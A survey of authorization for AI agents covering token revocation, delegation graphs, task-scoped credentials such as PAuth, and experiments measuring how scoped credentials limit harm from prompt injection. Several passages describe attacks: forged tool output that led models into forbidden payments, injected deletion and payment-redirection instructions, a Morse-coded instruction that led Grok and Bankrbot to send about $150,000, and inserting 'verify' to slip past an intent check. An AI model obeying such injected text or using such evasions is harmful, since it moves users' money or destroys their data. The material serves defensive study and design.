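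Even if all of this is true, the log-in still looks the same to the website as an ordinary log-in by the user, so Claude is impersonating the user, as with Meta's Muse. The integration protects the password but doesn't limit what Claude can click after logging in. A SUDP approval does cover the amount and the payee, but somebody has to build a custodian that can carry out the operation.

### Why a withdrawn token can keep working

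Suppose the bank issues the assistant a 10-minute token at 10:00, and Ana withdraws her permission at 10:04. The authorization server records this and refuses to renew the token. But if the payment system checks tokens offline, it checks only the signature and the claims. Neither has changed, so it will accept the token for another six minutes.

The bank can reduce this delay in three ways. It can shorten the token's lifetime. It can have the payment system check with the authorization server whether a token is still active, which is called introspection. Or it can publish a status list, a signed file in which the value at each token's position shows whether the bank has withdrawn it. With one bit per token, a list for a million tokens is 125 kilobytes before compression.

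Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a formula for the number of operations that an agent could still perform after a withdrawal:

*n* = *v* (*TTL* + *δ*)

Here *v* is the number of operations per minute, *TTL* is the token's lifetime, and *δ* is the time the authorization server takes to learn of the withdrawal. The two times are added because the server might issue a new token just before it learns of the withdrawal. If an agent performs six operations a minute and the server learns of the withdrawal after one minute, a ten-minute token allows up to 6 × (10 + 1) = 66 more operations.

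The table applies the same assumptions to an eight-hour working day. The last two rows assume an eight-hour token. For the status list, the formula uses the time between downloads instead of the token's lifetime.

| Method | Requests in eight hours | Longest continued access | Calls in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour token | 1 for a token | 481 minutes | 2,886 |
| One-hour token | 8 for tokens | 61 minutes | 366 |
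| Ten-minute token | 48 for tokens | 11 minutes | 66 |
| One-minute token | 480 for tokens | 2 minutes | 12 |
| Status list, downloaded every five minutes | 96 for the list | 6 minutes | 36 |
| Introspection at every call | 2,880 for checks | 1 minute | 6 |

For a bank with a million such agents, one-minute tokens would mean almost 17,000 token requests per second. Status lists scale better, because one download covers all the bank's customers. Introspection is the fastest way to cut off access, but the payment system can't check tokens while the authorization server is down. Each check also reveals to the authorization server that someone is using the token. If the payment system stores the answers for a few minutes to reduce requests, a revoked token can keep working for those minutes.

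These figures matter less for payments than for reading data, since a thief needs only one call to empty an account. A bank could use introspection for transfers and rely on expiry for balance enquiries. With a proxy such as MiniScope, revoking a credential can take effect at the next call, because every call goes through the proxy, where the user can change the stored permissions.

### Removing one link from a delegation graph

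Withdrawing permission from one agent is harder when several agents share its services. Suppose Ana's assistant and her bookkeeping agent have both delegated mail reading to the mail agent, which in turn uses the text-recognition program:

```
Ana -> assistant         -> mail agent -> text recognition
Ana -> bookkeeping agent -> mail agent
```

Ana now withdraws the link from the assistant to the mail agent. If the system cuts off the mail agent and everything after it, the bookkeeping agent can no longer get its invoices. The system could also make the opposite mistake and cut off too little. If the bookkeeping agent weren't involved and another company ran the text-recognition program, that program would keep its access if the withdrawal applied only within the mail provider's systems.

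Liu, Yu and Jiang propose a rule called VERA (Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents). In a delegation graph *G*, let reach(*G*) be all the agents that can be reached from a trusted starting point, here Ana, by following valid delegations. If Ana removes the link *e*, these agents lose their authority:

*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

The backslash means "without", so the formula gives the agents that had authority before the withdrawal but not afterwards. The mail agent keeps its authority because the path through the bookkeeping agent remains.

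If Ana removes both links to the mail agent, the system must calculate the effect of the two removals together. Removing either link alone cuts off nobody, so a system that calculated each removal separately and combined the results would leave the mail agent with access. In tests on random graphs, calculating removals separately failed to cut off at least one agent in about 21 percent of cases.

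Liu, Yu and Jiang also ran 25 combinations of workflows and inputs 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent was shared, meaning it had received authority from several others. They then simulated 320 withdrawals that left the shared agent another valid path. VERA kept the agent's access every time, while cutting off everything below the removed link always ended it. Both results follow from how the methods are defined. The finding that shared agents were common is more informative, although the researchers chose the workflows themselves.

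The organisation that runs the delegating agent signs each link, so a service can check the result without asking a central server. The organisation that runs the receiving agent signs a complete list of the links its agent has accepted, so nobody can hide a path that still gives the agent authority. VERA doesn't notify services of a withdrawal, and a service that hasn't learned of it will keep accepting the old link.

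The rule also works only if any one valid path is enough. It doesn't fit a payment that both Ana and her business partner must approve, or permissions that depend on the path. For example, if the bookkeeping agent allowed the mail agent to read only messages from suppliers, the mail agent should lose the wider access it had through the assistant. Liu, Yu and Jiang say such cases need different rules.

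### Work that continues after a withdrawal

Suppose Ana has paid Birch Ltd by cheque and tells the assistant to forget the invoice. The assistant stops, but the mail agent may still be searching her mailbox. Zhou and Zhang list this among the challenges of controlling agents. They also list stored results that remain after the right to read the original has ended, and queued actions that go ahead after someone has withdrawn approval.

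Revoking the mail agent's token ends its access to the mailbox, but doesn't delete the copy of the invoice the agent has already made. If the assistant has scheduled the transfer for the next morning, revoking its token may not cancel it, because the bank checked the token when it accepted the order. For the revocation to stop the transfer, the bank would have to check Ana's permission again before moving the money.

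If the connection fails just after the assistant orders the transfer, the assistant can't tell whether the bank received the order and may send it again. DPoP's replay check doesn't prevent a second payment, because the assistant creates a new proof with a new identifier for the second attempt. The bank needs a separate way to recognise a repeated order, such as a payment reference that it accepts only once.

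*CreepScope* (2026) similarly distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from keeping an agent's privileges to a minimum for as long as it holds them. The mail agent's search could pass every check even though it no longer served a purpose. It can continue until the token expires unless the assistant tells the mail agent that the task is over or somebody revokes the link between them.

### What a signed log can show

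VERA records withdrawals in a log. The organisation that granted a link signs the entry withdrawing it, which names the link and the time. From time to time, the log publishes a signed checkpoint with the number of entries, a hash of the history and a hash of the previous checkpoint. If someone later deletes Ana's withdrawal, anyone who saw a checkpoint that included it can detect the change, but a service that has never seen one has nothing to compare the log with.

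Suppose the log shows that Ana withdrew the mail agent's permission at 10:04, and the mail provider's records show that the agent read a message at 10:07. If both clocks were right, the two records together prove that the access came after the withdrawal, but not that the provider did anything wrong, because notice of the withdrawal may not have reached it by then. To settle that question, the provider would also have to record when it received the notice.

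How much a record proves about an action depends on what somebody signed. McGuinness's Actor Receipts show which agents took part. A DPoP proof shows that the assistant's key signed a request to the transfer address, but doesn't show the amount. If the custodian keeps Ana's approval from SUDP, it can show that her passkey signed a transfer of $240 to a particular account. In a dispute over the forged invoice, that record would count against Ana, because she approved the fraudster's account number.

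## How precisely can a credential describe a permitted task?

Ana could approve an exact transfer through SUDP because the assistant already had the amount and the account number. People often give an agent only a goal or a limit and leave it to work out the details.

A call to a service consists of an operator, the action to perform, and operands, the values used in that action. In the order to pay Birch Ltd, the operator is `transfer`, and the operands are the amount and the account number. A credential that restricts only the operator permits that action with any operands.

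### Six ways to describe Ana's errand

The loosest description of a permitted task is "my assistant may pay". An OAuth scope such as `payments` expresses this, and the bank can check it easily, but it covers any amount and any payee. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a scope such as `files.read` also leaves out the purpose of the task, the documents it concerns, the number of calls, and an expiry tied to the end of the task.

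The instruction "Pay $240 to Birch Ltd's account 55501234" fixes both the amount and the account. A Rich Authorization Request or a SUDP approval can express this instruction, as can a closed AP2 mandate if Ana pays by card. The bank compares each value with the payment order. Somebody has to know both values before Ana approves.

If the invoice hasn't arrived yet, Ana can set a limit, such as "pay Birch Ltd up to $300". A macaroon caveat, a Biscuit check or an AP2 amount range can express this limit. The bank will then accept a payment of $299 even if the invoice turns out to be for $240.

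The condition "Pay only if the invoice matches the order" is harder to check, because the bank has neither document. A service may be able to check a simpler condition by itself, such as Ibrahim and Li's example of a permission that holds only in the EU region. For Ana's condition, a third-party caveat could require confirmation from her accounting program, which has both documents. The bank would verify that the program confirmed the match, but not how it compared the documents. If the program compares only totals, a forged invoice for $240 with a new account number would still match.

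Ana might also say "pay half of what I owe Birch Ltd". The amount depends on a balance that Birch Ltd's system will report during the task, so a token issued beforehand can contain a limit but not the exact amount.

Finally, Ana might tell her agent to "settle my bills sensibly". *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual IETF draft that expires in January 2027, includes a `purpose` field for describing such tasks to the user and for later audits. It forbids servers to use the field to grant, widen or restrict access. A signature can prove that Ana wrote the instruction, but no exact comparison can determine whether a payment is sensible.

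| Ana's statement | What can express it | Who can check it | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| My assistant may pay | OAuth scope | The bank | Amount, payee and number of payments |
| Pay $240 to account 55501234 | Rich Authorization Request, SUDP approval, closed AP2 mandate | The bank or card companies | A repeated payment, or an account number that was wrong from the start |
| Pay Birch Ltd up to $300 | Macaroon caveat, Biscuit check, open AP2 mandate, or a Rich Authorization Request with a field for a maximum | The bank or card companies | Overpayment by up to $60, and repeated payments |
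| Pay only if the invoice matches the order | Third-party caveat, or a Biscuit check if the bank gets the necessary facts | Whoever has both documents | Differences that the comparison ignores |
| Pay half of what I owe | PAuth, described below | The bank, with a balance signed by Birch Ltd | A wrong balance, or a misreading of the task |
| Settle my bills sensibly | Signed text | A person or a language model | Anything that looks sensible to whoever judges it |

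### Why finer scopes aren't enough

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues argue that refining scopes cannot close the gap between operators and operands. One reason is that it would take too many scopes. If Ana has 40 payees and makes payments of up to $300 in whole dollars, the bank would need 40 × 300 = 12,000 scopes, before accounting for invoice numbers or dates. The bank could define scopes for ranges of amounts instead, but a scope for $200 to $300 would let the assistant overpay a $240 invoice. Another reason is that some values, such as a quarter of a future balance, don't exist yet when the user gives consent.

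Asking the user to confirm each call instead would bring back consent fatigue, and Sharma and colleagues expect people to switch on automatic approval.

Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization (PAuth) separates authorization for a task from general rules that apply to all tasks. A company may forbid its agents to spend more than $500 at a time, but if an employee asks an agent to pay $100, that rule doesn't entitle the agent to pay $499. PAuth treats the written task as the authorization, so a service accepts a call that follows from the task and asks the user about any other call.

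### How PAuth works out the expected call

In the paper's main example, a user has a Citi credit card and a Chase bank account, and writes: if the card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from the bank account. PAuth handles the task like this:

1. The user reviews the text and signs it. Software on the agent's side sends the signed text to both banks, along with descriptions of all the tools they offer.

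2. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program. The program may use only a small part of the Python language, including tool calls, arithmetic, conditions and a few operations on lists. The bank never runs it.

3. Ordinary software at each bank keeps the parts of the program that determine the bank's own call and discards the rest. Sharma and colleagues call the result an NL slice, where NL stands for natural language. The software then turns the slice into rules.

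4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. This call matches Citi's slice, so Citi returns the balance in a signed envelope. The envelope contains the value, $1,200, and a record of the call that produced it.

5. The agent orders the transfer at Chase and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, calculates the expected payment and compares it with the order.

Slightly simplified, Chase's slice looks like this:

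```
let balance = Citi.getBalance("Me@Citi")
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer("Me@Chase", "Citi@Chase", balance / 4)
```

With the signed balance, Chase calculates:

1,200 > 1,000

1,200 / 4 = 300

Suppose a prompt injection makes the agent order a transfer of $301 to Citi. Chase doesn't carry it out, and asks the user whether to send the money. It does the same if the agent tries to send the money to someone called John. Chase carries out an order for $300 to Citi without asking.

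The banks don't communicate directly, so the agent carries the balance from Citi to Chase. Without the envelope, a compromised agent could claim that the balance was $4,000 and order a payment of $1,000, and the amount would match Chase's calculation. The agent can't forge Citi's signature, and it can't pass off another figure from Citi as the balance, because the envelope records where each value came from.

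The same method can enforce conditions across companies. In one test task, the user asks an agent to buy the cheapest item in a shop if it costs no more than $80, and to pay the shop by bank transfer. The user doesn't specify the exact amount to pay. Before the bank sends the money, it checks signed envelopes from the shop to confirm that the cheapest item was within the budget, that the agent added it to the cart, and that the payment equals the cart's total.

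### What AuthBench measured

Sharma and colleagues built AuthBench to test PAuth. It contains 100 legitimate tasks and 634 adversarial calls. They adapted 95 of the tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test of how well agents withstand prompt injection, and wrote the other five, which are shopping tasks. The adversarial calls change an amount or a recipient, use a tool the task doesn't need, or skip a condition.

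| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Adversarial calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Refined | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

When PAuth "blocks" a call, the service asks the user to approve it. PAuth never refuses a call outright, so a user who approves one without reading the request can still let an attack through.

The refined wording adds missing details. For example, one original task asks the agent to update next month's rent payment, and the refined version specifies a rent of 1,200. The perfect score therefore applies to tasks that already state every value or how to obtain it. Even for such tasks, 100 successes out of 100 are consistent with a failure rate of about 3 percent, and these tasks aren't a random sample of what people ask agents to do.

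The adversarial calls test less than their number suggests, because once a rule sets the payment at $300, ordinary software will reject $301 every time. The model could still write the wrong program, so two of the researchers read the slices for all 100 tasks. They used GPT-4.1 for every task and three other models for some, and found no errors. The evidence is weakest for PAuth's most distinctive feature, calculations that span several services, because it comes from five shopping tasks written to test them.

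PAuth spares users many confirmations. Of the 100 tasks, 44 need at least three calls and 26 need at least five. A user who had to approve each call would also have to check intermediate values that do not appear in the task. Translating a task costs between 0.2 and 3.8 cents, depending on the model, and each service involved must pay for its own translation.

### What PAuth assumes

PAuth assumes that the task is unambiguous. Sharma and colleagues consider ambiguity a separate problem, since OAuth grants too much even for a task as clear as "transfer exactly $100 to Bob". That is a fair point, but anyone who deploys PAuth will also have to deal with ambiguous tasks. In AuthBench, 29 of the 100 original tasks were too vague or referred to details stored elsewhere.

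To pay the invoice in Ana's email, a model has to find the account number in the text of the message. PAuth uses a placeholder for such a result that no actual value can match, so the bank would check with Ana. The assistant could avoid this by reading the email first and adding the account number, highlighted, to the task that Ana signs. She would still have to notice if the number was forged, as with a Rich Authorization Request.

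Sharma and colleagues therefore also assume that the user carefully reviews every task. One review is less tiring than five confirmations, but a mistake in that review affects every later call.

Each service's model must also translate the task correctly. Sharma and colleagues argue that errors are mostly harmless because PAuth blocks everything that its rules don't permit. A wrong rule would usually block a legitimate payment, and would permit a wrong payment only if the values happened to match. This argument is weaker if the agent and the service misread the task in the same way. For example, "my balance" could mean the amount on the last statement or the amount owed today. If both models choose the wrong meaning, the agent's order will match the service's rule.

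The translating model receives tool descriptions from every connected service, so a malicious service could hide instructions in its description. This contradicts the paper's claim that nobody can prompt-inject the model because it has no access to outside data such as web pages.

Every service has to read the whole task. If Ana writes "pay half of what I owe Birch Ltd, and tell my lawyer that I dispute the rest", both her bank and Birch Ltd learn about the lawyer. Sharma and colleagues accept this loss of privacy because a service that hasn't seen a task can't check whether an agent is following it.

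It is less clear what prevents a second, identical payment. The paper says no permission remains after the task, but the matching procedure it describes has no step that marks a rule as used. Sharma and colleagues leave it to the services to handle related problems, such as an agent replaying an authorized call from another session.

### Do Rich Authorization Requests mean confirming every step?

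Rich Authorization Requests are less restrictive than *Beyond OAuth* claims. The paper dismisses them on the grounds that they need exact operands in advance and a separate permission for each call, so the user ends up confirming every step. But the `authorization_details` parameter is a list, so a user can approve several calls at once, and a service can define fields for limits as well as exact values.

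McGuinness's draft builds on both features. The agent submits a description of the task, called a Mission Intent, and the authorization server derives the permissions from it. For example, the server turns "Reconcile Q3 invoices and post adjustments under $500" into permission to read invoices issued from July to September and post accounting entries of up to $500. The user approves the permissions once, and the agent can then work on invoices that nobody had listed. The server stops issuing tokens when the task expires or someone revokes it.

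The agent could stay within the limit on each adjustment and still post the wrong amount, such as $499 where the invoices call for $20. The draft also doesn't limit the total, which it leaves to an experimental companion document. Under the draft alone, the agent could post a thousand adjustments of $499, for a total of $499,000.

Users of Rich Authorization Requests don't have to confirm every step. But when a value depends on a later calculation, they must either confirm the value once the agent knows it or accept a limit that also allows other values. PAuth can enforce the calculation itself, which neither Rich Authorization Requests nor McGuinness's draft offers.

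### Matching a task to scopes by meaning

A less ambitious approach keeps scopes but uses a model to decide which ones a task needs. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, place a trusted proxy between the user and the agent. The proxy records the user's original request and sends it to the authorization server. When the agent asks for scopes, the server compares them with the user's request and grants only those that fit. If Ana asks her assistant to find an invoice and the assistant requests permission to delete mail, the server should refuse.

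The researchers, who work at Cisco, tested two ways to make this comparison:

- In the similarity method, a model describes the ideal tool for the task. The server converts this description and those of all available tools into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It grants the request if the agent asked for the most similar tool and the similarity is high enough.

- In the reasoning method, the server asks a language model directly whether the requested tool suits the task. It repeats this for each tool.

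Researchers created the ASTRA dataset from 12 real MCP servers with 352 tools because no suitable test data existed. GPT-4o wrote tasks that each needed one, two or three tools from the same server, without naming the tools. The researchers then paired each task with right and wrong tools.

The similarity method rejected 45 percent of the valid requests, even for tasks with a single tool. The reasoning method did much better on those tasks but struggled with longer ones:

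| Tools needed | Share of approved requests that were valid | Share of valid requests that it approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 99% |
| 2 | 89% | 82% |
| 3 | 81% | 57% |

An agent usually needs all its tools to finish a task. If the server's decisions on three tools were independent, it would approve all three in 0.57³, or about 19 percent, of cases. El Helou and colleagues combined the decisions and found that the rate of wrong refusals reached 78 percent for tasks with three tools. Ana's simple errand needs about three, to search her mail, open the message and make the transfer.

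The reasoning method did better on three-tool tasks from an existing dataset called Toucan, where it approved 86 percent of the valid requests. These tasks often list the steps explicitly, so the method, like PAuth, works best for users who spell out what they want.

GPT-4o both wrote the ASTRA tasks and judged the requests, which may have made the test easier. The wrong tools were also chosen at random, whereas an attacker would pick one that sounds appropriate. Even a perfect match gives Ana's assistant only the right scopes, so with permission to use `transfer`, it could still pay anyone.

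In *CAPMAS*, Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026) trained a small model for the same job and tested it on ASTRA and another dataset. They report "perfect privilege bundle retrieval" for around 91 percent of tasks, in 17 milliseconds, with at most 10 of 3,176 tools selected. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the CAPMAS model chooses tools from a list it saw in training, while El Helou and colleagues' method judges tools the agent has requested. A selection of up to ten tools can also include several that a simple task doesn't need. CAPMAS puts the selected permissions into macaroons.

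### Checking intent along a delegation chain

A task can also change as agents pass it on. Ana asks her assistant to pay an invoice, the assistant asks another agent to "update supplier records", and that agent may ask a third for something Ana never wanted. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) proposes a central service that compares every subtask with the original request. Patil designed it for US government agencies, where a citizen's application may pass through agents run by several departments and contractors.

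The service enforces seven properties. For six of them, it applies fixed rules. For example, permissions can only get narrower, an agent can make only the calls on its list, and it can return only certain types of output. The seventh property is that each subtask preserves the user's intent, which the service checks in three stages:

1. A filter rejects subtasks that contain suspicious words, such as "exfiltrate".

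2. A small language model judges whether the subtask contradicts the original goal.

3. If the model finds a contradiction, but the subtask contains a harmless word such as "verify" or "calculate" and no suspicious ones, the service ignores the model's verdict.

The last stage reduces false alarms, but it also gives attackers an easy way to avoid the check. They can include the word "verify".

Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios, of which 150 were attacks:

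| Checks in use | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Intent, with the standard model | 13.3% |
| Permitted calls | 86.7% |
| Permitted outputs | 13.3% |
| Permitted calls and outputs | 100% |
| All three | 100% |

None of these combinations raised a false alarm. The fixed rules caught every attack on their own, so adding the intent check only stopped 20 of them sooner, before the agent received a token. When Patil reworded attacks to sound harmless, the intent check alone caught only 13 percent of them.

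Training the model on 190 examples from government work raised its detection rate on such examples from 1.7 to 88.3 percent. The paper also reports 88.3 percent for the 516 scenarios, but elsewhere reports that the intent check caught 20 of the 150 attacks in them, or 13.3 percent, so it is unclear how well the trained model did on the full test.

The perfect combined score also calls for caution. Patil, the sole author, acknowledges that he designed each attack so that one of the three checks could catch it. The output check looks only at labels such as "eligibility result", so it would accept a biased decision with the right label. Similarly, an agent allowed to read applicants' records could use them to profile people by race, and the call would look normal.

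Patil argues that no fixed procedure can judge intent perfectly from ordinary language. For example, "Assess applicant records for potential program ineligibility" could describe a routine review or a search for excuses to turn people down. He compares the problem to a theorem about the limits of analysing computer programs, but doesn't claim to have proved that it applies. The example is convincing without the theorem, because the same words fit both purposes.

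### What a signature proves and what a model judges

All three designs combine cryptography with a model's judgment, but in different places:

| Design | What cryptography proves | What fixed rules check | What a model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAuth | The user signed this text, and a particular service supplied each value | Whether a call matches the expected one | What the task means |
| Semantic scope matching | The authorization server issued this token | Whether the token's scopes cover the call | Which tools the task needs |
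| SentinelAgent | The central service approved each delegation | Permissions, calls and types of output | Whether a subtask fits the goal |

Signing a token doesn't make the choice of its scopes more reliable. If the authorization server's model wrongly classifies an errand as requiring `delete_mail`, the server signs a token with that scope, and the mail provider can't distinguish it from a token whose scope was chosen correctly. The translation from plain language to access rules that South and colleagues propose has a similar weakness, but a person is supposed to check the rules before the agent starts.

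Zhou and Zhang separate the obligation to express what the user permits in a policy from the obligation to enforce that policy. In their example, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential for sending mail in general, so the mail service verifies the credential and lets the agent write to Bob. The system lost the restriction when it converted the policy into a credential, without any model making a mistake.

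They express the second obligation as a condition, which in simplified form is:

*E*(credential and checks) ⊆ *E*(approved policy)

The credential and the checks must allow only effects that the user approved, such as sending a certain document to a certain person. Ordinary software can test this if what they allow and what the user approved are both written in a sufficiently simple rule language, and if somebody has accurately described what each tool does. Such descriptions go out of date. For example, a tool may start to forward data to another company while its name and inputs stay the same.

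### Goals whose steps nobody knows yet

If Ana asks her assistant to pay her bills, neither of them knows yet how many there are, how much she owes or where to find them, so she can't approve an exact list of tool calls in advance.

Zhou and Zhang point out that the permissions an agent needs also depend on how it does the task. The assistant could open only the messages from Ana's known suppliers, or it could send her whole mailbox to an online bookkeeping service to find the bills. A system that works out the fewest permissions for a given plan, as MiniScope does, could grant exactly what the second plan needs without detecting that the first plan would have been enough.

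They therefore want agents to compare plans before requesting access. Let *G* be the permissions the user has already granted, and *A*(*π*) the permissions that plan *π* needs. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should look for one that satisfies:

*A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*

If several plans qualify, the agent should weigh how much each one exposes, what it costs and how much effort it requires from the user. Sometimes no plan is clearly best. For example, one may need access to sensitive files on Ana's computer, and another may send less sensitive data to an outside company. The agent can then show her both.

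An agent often has to gather information before it can plan. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing this stage separately. Ana could first let the assistant read messages from her suppliers, but not pay anyone. It would return a list of five bills, and she could approve the payments together, with fixed amounts and account numbers. This would turn her vague goal into exact statements that the bank can check. Zhou and Zhang offer this as a direction for research and haven't tested it.

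Staged approval takes more of Ana's time than a single instruction, and it doesn't suit bills that arrive while she is on holiday. For open-ended tasks, McGuinness recommends conditions that must hold for every item. Ana could allow payments only to suppliers she has paid before, only to the same accounts as last time, and only up to $300 each. The bank can check these conditions without knowing the bills in advance.

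She would probably also want to limit the total. If she sets a limit of $1,000 and two agents are paying bills at the same time, each could see $300 remaining and spend it. Zhou and Zhang suggest that, before each payment, the system check the remaining amount and reserve the money in a single step, so that two agents can't claim the same $300.

A payment reference lets the bank recognise an order that a program repeats after a failed connection. But a language model may instead split a $240 payment into two of $120, which the bank would treat as new orders. The system should keep the original $240 reserved until somebody finds out whether that payment went through.

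None of these limits defines "sensibly." If the five bills total $700 and Ana has $500 in her account, each payment could satisfy her conditions, but she would still have to say which supplier can wait.

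## How much harm do scoped credentials prevent when an agent is misled?

A credential can't define a sensible payment, but it may stop the assistant from doing something plainly outside its task. Suppose an email contains a prompt injection that tells the assistant to delete all of Ana's invoices. She loses them only if the model chooses to delete them and the mail provider carries out the deletion. A credential can prevent only the second step. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) likewise locates the security failure where the call reaches the tool, not where outside text influences the model.

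Many tests report only the share of attacks that succeed. A low share can mean that the model ignored the attack or that the service refused the request. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measures the two events separately:

*H* = *C* × *E*

*C* is 1 if the model requests something outside the task's permissions, and *E* is 1 if the service carries out the request. Each is 0 otherwise. The harm *H* is therefore 1 only if both events happen.

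### The same request under four credentials

Language models are partly random, which makes credentials hard to compare. In separate runs, a model might request a deletion under a broad token and a harmless read under a narrow one, and the narrow token would get credit for the model's choice. Hagverdiyev therefore recorded each request once and replayed it:

1. The model gets a task, such as summarising the file `report.txt`, and asks to read the file.

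2. The service returns the file with an injected instruction, such as a fake system message to delete it.

3. The model chooses its next request. The test software stores the action, the resource and any arguments.

4. The software submits the stored request under each of four conditions. It resets the service each time, so that one deletion can't affect the next result.

5. If the service refuses the request, the model gets one more decision.

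| Condition | What the service checks |
|---|---|
| Broad bearer token | Signature, audience, task and expiry, but not the action or the resource |
| Scoped token | Also whether the task permits this action on this resource |
| Sender-constrained token | The same scope, and a DPoP proof |
| External policy engine | The same scope, evaluated by a separate program called Open Policy Agent |

The 128 scenarios cover files, calendars, mail and payments. The injected instructions are to destroy something, disclose data, cause an outside effect such as sending an email, or extend the model's own access. Five small, locally run models each went through every scenario ten times.

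| Model | Valid decisions after the injection | Requests outside the task | Carried out with the broad token | Carried out under each scoped condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |

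The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, and 405 of them failed even with the broad token. In one, the model named a calendar that didn't exist. Without the replay, such failures could have been wrongly attributed to a scoped token.

The service refused none of the 2,463 permitted requests. After a refusal, a model's next decision counted as safe if the model stopped using tools or made a permitted request that succeeded. The share of safe decisions ranged from 54 percent for Mistral to 100 percent for Qwen3, and no second attempt caused harm. The experiment didn't check whether the models finished the user's task.

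### Why the scoped conditions scored zero

Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for every task and counted a request as harmful only if it fell outside them. Under the three scoped conditions, the service refused exactly those requests, so any result other than zero would have revealed a bug. Like Prakash's tests of the Agent Identity Protocol, this shows that the software enforces its own rules. Hagverdiyev also says the zeros were to be expected. The broad-token column is more informative because it shows how much harm these models would have done without a scope check.

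Real permissions are rarely as narrow as those in the experiment, which could limit an agent to reading one file. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a common type of GitHub token that lets an agent use about 40 tools in every repository the user can access. Of those tools, 16 can change data.

Sender constraint and the policy engine prevented no further harm in the main experiment. There were no stolen tokens for the DPoP proof to block, and the policy engine applied the same permissions as the scoped token. In a separate check, the DPoP version rejected stolen tokens and reused proofs.

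Hagverdiyev also tested Llama 3.2 3B on six AgentDojo tasks, three on banking and three on calendars. With injected text, the benchmark recorded a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs with broad permissions and in none of 24 with scoped ones. But the model completed the user's task in only 5 of the broad runs and 6 of the scoped runs, and it often failed before it reached the injected text. A third of all the AgentDojo runs ended because the model produced an invalid request. Because the model completed so few tasks, these results are weak evidence that scoped credentials leave useful work intact.

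Such simple attacks may not mislead larger models. Hagverdiyev ran the scenarios with GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3, which made 487 valid decisions after an injection. None went outside the task, so the credentials had nothing to block.

### Attacks written for prize money

A larger test used current models and more inventive attackers. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to talk a simulated bank's agent into paying someone its rules didn't allow. The 14 models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In half of the test, ordinary software checked each transfer against a list of permitted recipients and other limits before it went through.

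Three levels of the contest allowed payments only to certain recipients. At those levels, the models made forbidden payments in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. Five of the 14 models made no forbidden payments even without the check.

The 140 failures came from only 24 of the 790 contest sessions, and one session accounted for 67 of them. In the most successful trick, which worked on seven models, the attacker wrote a message that looked like output from the bank's recipient-verification tool. The check stopped these payments because it tested the actual recipient and did not use the conversation.

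Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, and designed and ran the test alone. The main result is less open to bias than most, because it comes from a record of the transfers, and Uchibeke has published most of the data.

The check didn't stop the agent from paying permitted recipients at an attacker's request. It let through payments in 25,370 runs, and Uchibeke didn't determine how many of them had a legitimate purpose.

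### The wrong payee

If Ana's assistant has the `payments` scope, its permissions allow a transfer to the fraudster's account. Under Hagverdiyev's definition, *C* would be 0 and the payment wouldn't count as harmful. *ToolFence* (2026) calls this a within-tool attack and considers it harder to stop than an attack that uses an unexpected tool.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), who also developed PAuth, measured in *Ajar* how much opportunity different rules leave for such attacks. They presented each defence with calls that AgentDojo's tasks didn't need and recorded which ones it would allow. In one task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises the standing order for the rent to $1,200. An injected instruction tells the agent to use the same tool to redirect the user's Spotify payment to the attacker. A rule that lists only permitted tools has to allow both calls or block both.

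The table compares two simple lists with five existing defences. All five rely on a language model, either to write a policy or plan for the task or to judge each call:

| Rule or defence | Attacks it would allow | Legitimate tasks completed without it | Legitimate tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 99 of 609 | – | – |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 74 of 581 | 92.4% | 89.0% |
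| AC4A | 46 of 609 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Progent | 34 of 609 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Permission Assistant | 25 of 609 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 16 of 609 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| List of exact tools and values | 1 of 609 | – | – |

The ranking of neighbouring defences is uncertain, because repeated runs of the same defence produced different results for 2 to 9 percent of calls. The gap between the two lists is much clearer, since checking the values as well as the tool removed almost all the attacks. But Sharma and colleagues took the exact values from the benchmark's own solutions, and a real service wouldn't know the new rent before someone had read the notice.

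A defence that takes the missing values from the notice lets an attacker supply them. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested sessions in which the user gave the landlord's account number and a forged notice gave another. Progent, which updates its permissions as the agent reads, permitted a payment to the forged account in 8 of 80 sessions. A policy derived only from the user's words never permitted that payment.

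Misled agents have already lost money. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an attacker who hid a transfer instruction in Morse code and asked xAI's model Grok to decode it. Grok passed the instruction to Bankrbot, a program with access to a cryptocurrency wallet, which sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. In another case, which its operator reported as an error, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent about $450,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for roughly $320. A limit on the recipient or the amount could have blocked either payment.

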